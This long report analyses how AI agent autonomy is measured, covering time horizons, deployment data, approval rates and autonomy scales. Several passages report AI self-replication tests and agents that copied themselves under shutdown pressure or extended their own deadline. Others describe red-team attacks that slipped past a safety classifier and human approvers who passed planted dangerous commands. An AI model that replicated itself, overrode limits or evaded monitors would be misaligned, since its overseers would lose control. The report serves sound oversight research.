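With so few long tasks, an agent's results on easy ones can distort its horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Occasional failures at easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at longer tasks. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled to more than two hours.

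The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high, and correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. But METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and tasks that people fail may be longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Nobody yet knows the combined effect of the two corrections.

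The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In March 2025 METR found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling times by less than 10%. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. METR can therefore be fairly confident that horizons are growing exponentially while being unsure whether a particular model is above or below eight hours. A company that used eight hours as a threshold could not have known whether Opus 4.5 had crossed it.

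Even if time horizons were measured precisely, the same proportional increase would not always represent the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

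Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are fairly similar for maths and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models are poor at interpreting screens. Dividing 289 minutes by those factors gives about three to seven minutes. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. A time horizon given without the kind of task is almost as incomplete as a driving level given without its operational design domain.

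### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks than the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's older measurements became unreliable.

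The models did much worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and maths, where software can check the answers. Training a model to choose a good research direction is much harder, because success is hard to define and may take months to confirm.

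OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use coding agents show a similar pattern (*Research acceleration*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

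In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that horizons badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, he calculates horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. But he used horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than ones METR had measured, so some of the gap could come from the extrapolation. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

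Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap, if not its size. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. On the other hand, the people METR times are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. A "two-hour" task may therefore take an experienced employee less than two hours.

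### Discretion, scope and unsupervised time

Of the nine readings of autonomy in the first section's table, the time horizon is closest to how long an agent could keep working usefully without help. But it measures this only indirectly, through task difficulty, and METR's method holds discretion, scope and unsupervised time roughly fixed.

METR keeps discretion fairly low by using self-contained tasks with clear instructions and criteria for success. An agent told to make a program run twice as fast can choose how to do it, and a longer task probably involves more of these choices. But the agent does not have to decide whether the program is worth improving, or whether the extra speed justifies making the code harder to read.

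Kwa notes that none of the tasks involves a person over several turns, so the agent also never has to find out what somebody wants. He asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two, so Kwa thinks there is no right answer.

The November tasks that asked models to design evaluations gave them much more discretion. The poor results suggest that a long horizon on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that a model would use wide discretion well. A manager can still give a vague goal to an agent that handles such goals badly, and an agent that misunderstands its goal may be more dangerous than one that gets stuck.

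The test environment fixes scope by giving weak and strong models the same files and tools, so a model with ten times its predecessor's horizon has not gained access to anything. An agent also doesn't need a long horizon to do a lot of damage. An engineer with the same key could have deleted PocketOS's database in perhaps a minute. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4's horizon as four minutes, so even that much older model would have been more likely than not to succeed at a typical one-minute software task.

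METR runs agents without supervision because it wants to know what they can do by themselves. Its reviewers check suspicious runs afterwards, when they can change a score but can't stop the agent. METR's time horizon would be the same whether a customer approved every action or left the agent alone all weekend.

A longer horizon could still lead to more unsupervised time, because people have more reason to leave an agent alone overnight if it usually finishes a day's work than if it usually gets stuck in the first ten minutes. However, a test without people cannot measure how long they actually leave deployed agents alone.

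Kwa warns against converting horizons directly into human work saved. An agent with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Some jobs are not worth handing over until an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, far above the 50% and 80% success rates at which METR reports horizons. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, or even a perfect agent might appear never to reach 99%.

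### Tests of self-replication

Other evaluations test whether an agent can perform a specific dangerous action, such as self-replication, which the AI companies' first autonomy thresholds covered. Once an agent has copies running on other computers, switching off the original is not enough to stop it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench in 2025 to test the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. The agent would have to obtain computing power, copy its own weights onto it and keep the copies running. A model might be good at some of these and poor at others, so RepliBench tests them separately, which is also safer than letting an agent try to escape.

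*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI evaluations in which models' self-replication scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts by models to replicate.

A model that scores 60% could have a higher or lower chance of escaping. Suppose replication required four steps in a row, and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all four about 13% of the time. A model that could retry failed steps would do better, while one that always failed at an essential step would never succeed, however high its average. The average still shows progress, but the weakest skill may matter more.

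*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might contribute to loss of control. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because one of the two studies that tested it, by Pan and colleagues, supported the claim that models can replicate, while the other, RepliBench, provided weak evidence against it. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it is out of date as a guide to what current models can do.

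*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, adds newer evidence that models can self-replicate. It also warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, which would make the agents much harder to contain. Each generation of models brings replication closer to running on cheap, widely available hardware.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes between a self-replicating agent that a person releases deliberately and one that replicates on its own initiative. Both could spread to the same computers and go unnoticed for the same length of time, so their scope and unsupervised time would be identical. They would differ in discretion, because only the second decided to replicate itself. A test of whether an agent can copy itself when told to is directly relevant to the first danger, but to assess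 the second, evaluators also need to know whether it would do so without being told.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to testing that decision. The researchers had agents keep an AI service running as demand changed, and observed whether the agents copied themselves. In a newer scenario, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to reclaim resources, which gives the agent a stronger reason to copy itself.

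An agent that copies itself in such a test may simply be doing its job, since adding copies is an ordinary way to handle more demand. It is more worrying if the agent exceeds a resource limit or ignores an instruction not to spread, because then it has overridden a decision that a person made. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that agents have attempted to replicate in other controlled tests, but typically in response to specific triggers in the situation.

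Better tests can resolve only part of the uncertainty. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed achieved high external validity, meaning good evidence that its results would carry over to real use. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities. Nobody should release a model onto the internet to see whether it can survive there. Researchers can use a sandbox to test whether an agent can start a copy of itself, but not whether a hosting company would notice the copy and shut it down before it made another.

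## How long do deployed agents run without a person, and does it matter?

Deployed coding agents usually run for less than a minute before stopping, although a few run for hours. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice, which covers Claude Code and the agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. Its Claude Code figures measure actual running time, unlike METR's time horizon.

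### Turns in Claude Code

Anthropic timed *turns*, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. If Claude works on a bug for 40 seconds, asks which of two fixes the user prefers, and works for another 50 seconds after the answer, it has taken two turns, of 40 and 50 seconds.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so the change was among the very longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to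 more tightly defined work.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious tasks. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Turn lengths are weak evidence for this, since most turns may be short because most requests are small. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

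Outside data show a similar pattern. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, and found a median Claude Code turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions in spring 2026 and gives a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so one minute is the lowest figure it can produce. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described runs of 15 to 25 minutes as relatively long.

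None of these figures measures unsupervised time, which can be shorter than a turn if the user is watching, or far longer if, for example, a 20-second turn breaks something that nobody notices until the following week.

### Approvals and interruptions

As users gained experience, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

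The interruption figures support only part of this explanation. They suggest that experienced users watch some of the time, but users don't interrupt the other 91% of turns, and the data don't show whether they were watching and satisfied or simply away. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And not every interruption prevents a mistake, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

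People correct an agent more often after it has finished than while it is working. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Correcting it afterwards works for a badly written function, which the user can reject, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

An agent can also prompt a check by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in only about 3% of turns. The two studies covered different groups of users, and neither result shows whether Claude asked at the right moments.

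Claude Code has since made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans, starting August 14, 2026. In this mode a separate automated check, called a *classifier*, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The February approval figures therefore describe settings that many new users no longer start with.

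### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic had less information about its customers' agents because it could see their individual tool calls but could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude rated a random sample of 998,481 of these calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. A call scored low on autonomy if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and a score of 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm.

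Anthropic found few clusters of similar actions that scored high on both risk and autonomy. One involved hiding code that steals digital keys inside what looked like ordinary software features, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. There may be more clusters high on both scales than Anthropic found, because it excluded those with too few customers, and a dangerous new use could easily start with one or two.

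A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

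These figures depend on Claude's judgments, which the researchers could not check because privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data. If Claude tends to underrate the risk of actions like its own, the averages will be too low. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later. Sampling by tool call gives more weight to an agent that makes many small changes than to one that makes a single large payment. The sample covers one company's models over a few months, and almost half of it is software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test.

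### Longer runs and more agents at once

Later data from OpenAI show that heavy users now run several agents in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex, the company's coding agent, running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running it for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. In the week before June 11, nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

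Some single runs are also long. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three sets of code changes for him to review. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a draft paper, without any research advice from a person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) links to a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These are selected successes, and Vorwerck's article promotes auto mode, so they show that long runs are possible but not that they are typical.

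### Why clock time is a poor unit

An agent can run for hours and do very little. One of the longest turns that jellyfishresearch examined lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test to finish. Always-on agents are a more extreme case. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent is idle most of the time and starts short runs when a timer goes off or a message arrives, though a user may experience it as running indefinitely. It could be the most autonomous agent in a company if autonomy is measured by the time since someone switched it on, but one of the least autonomous if it is measured by the length of each run.

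Researchers have to decide how much of an agent's waiting to count as running time. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes and exclude longer ones, so a 29-minute wait for a test adds 29 minutes, while a 31-minute wait adds none.

Faster models create the opposite problem. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast. If everything in a 45-minute turn sped up by that much, the turn would take 18 minutes. The agent would look less autonomous even though it had done the same things.

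Running agents in parallel multiplies the number of actions taken each minute. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds takes 540 actions in 45 minutes, and 20 such agents take 10,800. A person would need 15 hours to look at each of those actions for five seconds. Wilmers and colleagues found that even for Anthropic's non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week.

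People also can't always rely on an agent to track time. In three of the five research runs, software had shortened the agent's conversation history. The agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The mistake was harmless, but a time limit is safer if it runs on a clock that the agent doesn't control.

### Approval, observation and reversal

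"Ten hours without a person" is also ambiguous. *Time without approval* is how long an agent acts without anyone authorising its actions. *Time without observation* is how long it acts without anyone watching it. The *reversal window* is how long after a wrong action someone can still undo the harm.

Suppose an engineer starts an agent at 10 p.m. and reads its work at 8 a.m. For ten hours, nobody approves or observes what the agent does. If it has only drafted code changes, which do nothing until she accepts them, she can discard them all. If it has deleted files that the storage company keeps for a week, she still has several days to restore them. If it has been emailing customers and each email can be recalled for only one minute, she is hours too late to recall most of them.

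Clock time matters in this example because the emails can be reversed for only a minute and the draft code for a week. An action can be undone only if someone checks it before its window closes, and the window can differ for every action the agent takes. A ten-hour limit on unsupervised time would be stricter than necessary for the draft code and 600 times too long for the emails.

Some users already supervise agents this way. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, lets agents work freely on most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when the agents can change live infrastructure.

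### Counting actions between effective checks

The number of actions agents can take between effective checks is a better measure than hours. It doesn't rise while an agent waits for a test, or fall when a faster model takes the same actions in less time. If nobody checks the 20 parallel agents until the end of their 45 minutes, the count is 10,800. If each agent gets an effective check after every ten actions, at most 200 actions can go unchecked at once.

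Anthropic has published a similar figure for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average (about five for novices and 12 for experts), and sometimes to more than 100. But a new prompt isn't necessarily an effective check, because the user may type "carry on" without reading anything. The figures also leave out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably has longer gaps between checks.

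"Action" needs a careful definition too. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* describes an experimental feature in which Claude writes code that makes several tool calls in one step. If a company counted steps, switching this feature on could make its agents look more closely supervised. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in 100 seconds might have used only a few commands. Counting effects, such as each file deleted, message sent or payment made, would be better. But a $5 payment and a $5 million payment would each still count as one action, so the count cannot replace a measure of scope.

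### Can anyone know that a check is effective?

The main objection to this measure is that nobody can tell in advance whether a check will work. A permission request looks like a check, but the user may be clicking "approve" out of habit. If people find out only after something has gone wrong which checks worked, they can't do the count in time to use it.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A measure that treated every human approval as effective oversight would have rated these sessions as supervised at every step.

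The experiment also suggests that planting mistakes and counting how many a check catches could answer the objection. Suppose an agent keeps attempting dangerous commands and a person has a 13.6% chance of refusing each one. On average, about six would get through before the first refusal. If the chance were 5%, 19 would get through. The classifier, with an 89% chance of refusing each command, would usually stop the first attempt.

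That calculation assumes each chance to catch a mistake is independent of the others, which is doubtful. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, whereas at a rate of 13.6% they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve every action would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

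Tests with planted mistakes have limits too. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are subtle. In a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. An agent that deliberately hid its actions might get past a check that had caught every planted mistake.

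The objection is therefore right about concealed or unfamiliar failures, but much weaker for ordinary ones. It also applies to limits based on hours, since requiring someone to look every 30 minutes helps only if looking works. A cautious assessor could treat every check as ineffective until someone had tested it in realistic conditions, including late in a long session. Many agents would then have far higher counts than their owners expect, because an untested morning review would not reset the count.

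Asking people to approve fewer things might make their checks more effective. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so this doesn't prove that people catch more mistakes in them. But 11 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey preferred to check in at key milestones. Someone who makes five decisions in a session can also give each one more attention than someone who makes 200.

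## Can an agent's discretion be graded?

The number of actions an agent takes between checks does not show how many choices it made itself. An agent that books 20 flights from a list has less discretion than one that chooses a destination and books a single flight. Researchers have tried to grade discretion, mostly with numbered levels like those for self-driving cars.

### Five roles for the user

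Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They illustrate their five levels with a research report on the economics of generative AI. The table applies the same levels to booking a work trip for Ana, an employee who has to attend a conference in Lisbon.

| Level and user's role | What the user controls | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| **1** Operator | All the planning and decisions. The agent helps when asked. | Ana picks the dates and airline. She asks the agent to compare three fares and fill in a form. |
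| **2** Collaborator | A shared plan. The user can edit it, divide up the work and take over at any time. | Ana edits the agent's plan, chooses the hotel herself and leaves it the flights. |
| **3** Consultant | Preferences and feedback. The user can pause the agent but may be unable to take over. | The agent leads. It asks whether Ana would rather fly early or stay an extra night. |
| **4** Approver | Permission for consequential actions, and help when the agent is stuck. | The agent picks everything and asks Ana to approve a €900 payment. |
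| **5** Observer | An emergency off-switch. The user can also read the activity log. | The agent books and pays. Ana reads the confirmation. |

Up to level 4, the agent takes over more and more of the planning. The step to level 5 mainly affects supervision, because a level 4 agent already chooses the flights and hotel, and level 5 removes Ana's chance to refuse them. None of the levels determines an agent's scope. A level 2 agent could hold the company's credit card, while a level 5 agent could be practising on a fake travel site.

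### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. To support this, they describe how one agent would work at each level of autonomy while its model, tools and computer stay the same.

This is convincing when the scaffold enforces the level. If the payment tool does nothing until Ana clicks "approve", even a highly capable model has to wait for her. It is less convincing when the level is only an instruction in the prompt, since the model may not follow it.

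*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of this kind in the beer distribution game, a simulation of a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer that order stock from one another. An AI agent ran each company. In each run, one agent received a prompt for a level from 1 to 5, while the other three stayed at level 3. The level 1 prompt put the user in charge of every decision, and the level 5 prompt told the agent to work independently. The researchers ran each level 12 times at each company, for a total of 240 runs.

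They scored each run's autonomy with the formula

score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

where IR, the initiative rate, is the share of tasks the agent created itself, and CR, the consultation rate, is the share on which it consulted the user. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were near the top and the mean was 0.83, so the prompts did not spread the agents evenly across the scale. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may not fully control autonomy.

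The formula may also be partly responsible. Each agent began with three goals and could break them into smaller tasks. If it created 12 tasks, its initiative rate would be 12/15, or 0.8. With equal weights, it would score 0.4 even if it consulted the user on all 15 tasks. An agent could raise its score by splitting its goals into more tasks, without deciding anything more important.

Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant effect at the other two companies. Trumpler and colleagues take this as support for treating autonomy and capability as separate dimensions. But the evidence is weak, because they compared autonomy with cost, not with the ability of different models. The simulated user also approved every request, so the effect of real supervision is unknown.

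### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below the level claimed (an "autonomy case"). An outside body, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, would then run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database.

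The proposed test, called an *assisted evaluation*, assigns an agent a level based on how much help it needs from a user. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, the user grants approvals, then gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. If the required success rate were 80%, a booking agent that never consults anyone but gets a third of its trips wrong would fail the first round. It would miss level 5 because it is bad at booking, even though Ana has no say in what it does. The test works better for competent agents, since one that needs Ana's approval to pay would get stuck in the first round and pass in the second.

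A certificate would not guarantee that a person is involved, either. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A level 1 agent could obey every instruction from an AI operator while no human watched either of them. US weapons policy avoids this problem by defining an operator as a person.

### Other scales

Google DeepMind researchers had published a similar scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At levels 1 to 5, the AI acts as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, respectively. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people can still choose a lower one. Feng and colleagues link capability and autonomy less closely, since they think even a weak agent can work at a high level of autonomy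 on simple tasks.

The two scales are easy to confuse because both include a consultant, which is the AI on DeepMind's scale and the user on Feng and colleagues' scale. Ana asks the AI for advice in the first case, and the AI asks her in the second. At level 5, DeepMind's agent can judge when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' agent has no way to consult them. In 2023 the DeepMind researchers listed their level 5 as "not yet unlocked". Coding agents now work overnight unsupervised, but whether they qualify depends on how well they judge when to ask for help.

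*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model picks between branches, for example by sending a user's request to the flights page or the hotels page. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

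"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks grow as people give up control, and finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. It bases this on a review of research and products, sorted by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and not on measurements of risk. Its historical example is a Cold War false alarm in which US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved, but they caught the error because they had a second source of information.

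Writing code is also an imperfect sign of danger. An agent that writes three lines to convert euros into dollars fits the table's description of the highest level. An agent that can only use ready-made functions is one level lower, even if one of those functions pays out €90,000. In their main text, Mitchell and colleagues use a narrower definition, code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude the currency converter.

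Cihon, Stein and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, avoid judging the model at all by reading the scaffold's code. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, and rated each one lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, use set tools or run any code.
- **Environment:** whether it runs in a restricted container or directly on the user's machine.
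- **Orchestration:** whether the sequence of interactions is fixed, limited or unlimited.
- **Human involvement:** whether the agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.
- **Observability:** whether users get a dashboard, only logs or nothing.

Much of this depends on individual settings. AutoGen's "human_input_mode", for example, can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". The researchers rated eight of the ten applications as able to run arbitrary code and seven as never consulting the user.

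Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools.

Code inspection is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent, but it measures scope and supervision better than discretion. Cihon and colleagues leave the specificity of the agent's goals out of their assessment because the scaffold does not determine it. The same code would handle a precise request, such as "book the 9:10 on Tuesday", and one that leaves more to the agent, such as "sort out my trip".

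### Choices inside an approved step

At level 4, Ana sees one request to pay €900. If she approves it, she also accepts a 6 a.m. departure, a non-refundable fare and a hotel 40 minutes from the conference, whether or not she noticed them. Another level 4 agent might make far more choices before asking for approval.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for molecular research, proposes a ratio that would separate the two:

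R = mandatory human checkpoints / consequential decisions

One checkpoint for four decisions gives a ratio of 0.25, and one for 40 gives 0.025. The ratio is a useful addition to a level, but somebody has to decide what counts as a decision. Choosing a hotel could be one decision or three (price, location and cancellation terms). The ratio also counts a checkpoint in full even if the person reviewing at that point cannot see the choices that led up to it.

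Some important choices are too small for an agent to mention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. One task was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts failed. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. Designers would not make an agent ask permission for a choice that small, even though it caused most of the failures.

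A monitoring program might find such choices afterwards. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can identify consequential choices that the user never saw, and whether they can point to the evidence. The choices include assumptions that agents made because their instructions were incomplete.

### Vague instructions

If Ana tells a level 5 agent which flights, hotel and room to book, the agent has almost nothing left to decide. If she tells a level 2 agent to "sort out Lisbon", it has to decide dozens of details in its first draft of the plan, and she will correct only the ones she notices. The level 2 agent may have more discretion, even though Ana is more involved.

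Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by using the same request at all five levels. That isolates the effect of the user's role, but in practice the wording of requests varies widely. Discretion can therefore be graded for a particular task and instruction by listing the choices that matter and who made each one, but a single grade for an agent in all its uses would mean much less.

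Grading real conversations is one way to take the wording into account. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations by how much control the person kept, from "AI handles alone" to "complete human involvement". But some categories need information that a conversation doesn't contain. "Equal partnership", for instance, requires the person and the AI system to do better together than either would alone, and a transcript shows only what they did together.

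### Approval without scrutiny

Levels 1 to 4 assume that users pay attention when an agent consults them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task and the interface.

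*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers examined the effects of involving users at each stage. Involvement helped people repair bad plans and fix errors, but it did not align their trust with whether the result was right. Plausible-looking plans could mislead them, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

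Giving people better information may not solve this. After watching people use Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 participants tasks the agent had completed and asked whether its answers were correct. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in another study of 12 people.

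Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new interface. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to assume that a clearer explanation makes approval more careful.

Approving a plan in advance may work better than trying to catch mistakes as they happen. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

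Paying less attention is sometimes reasonable. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI system. But some noticed only later that they had checked too little, and people could keep prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result worked. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved something clearly dangerous, which suggests that people also check too little when the stakes look high.

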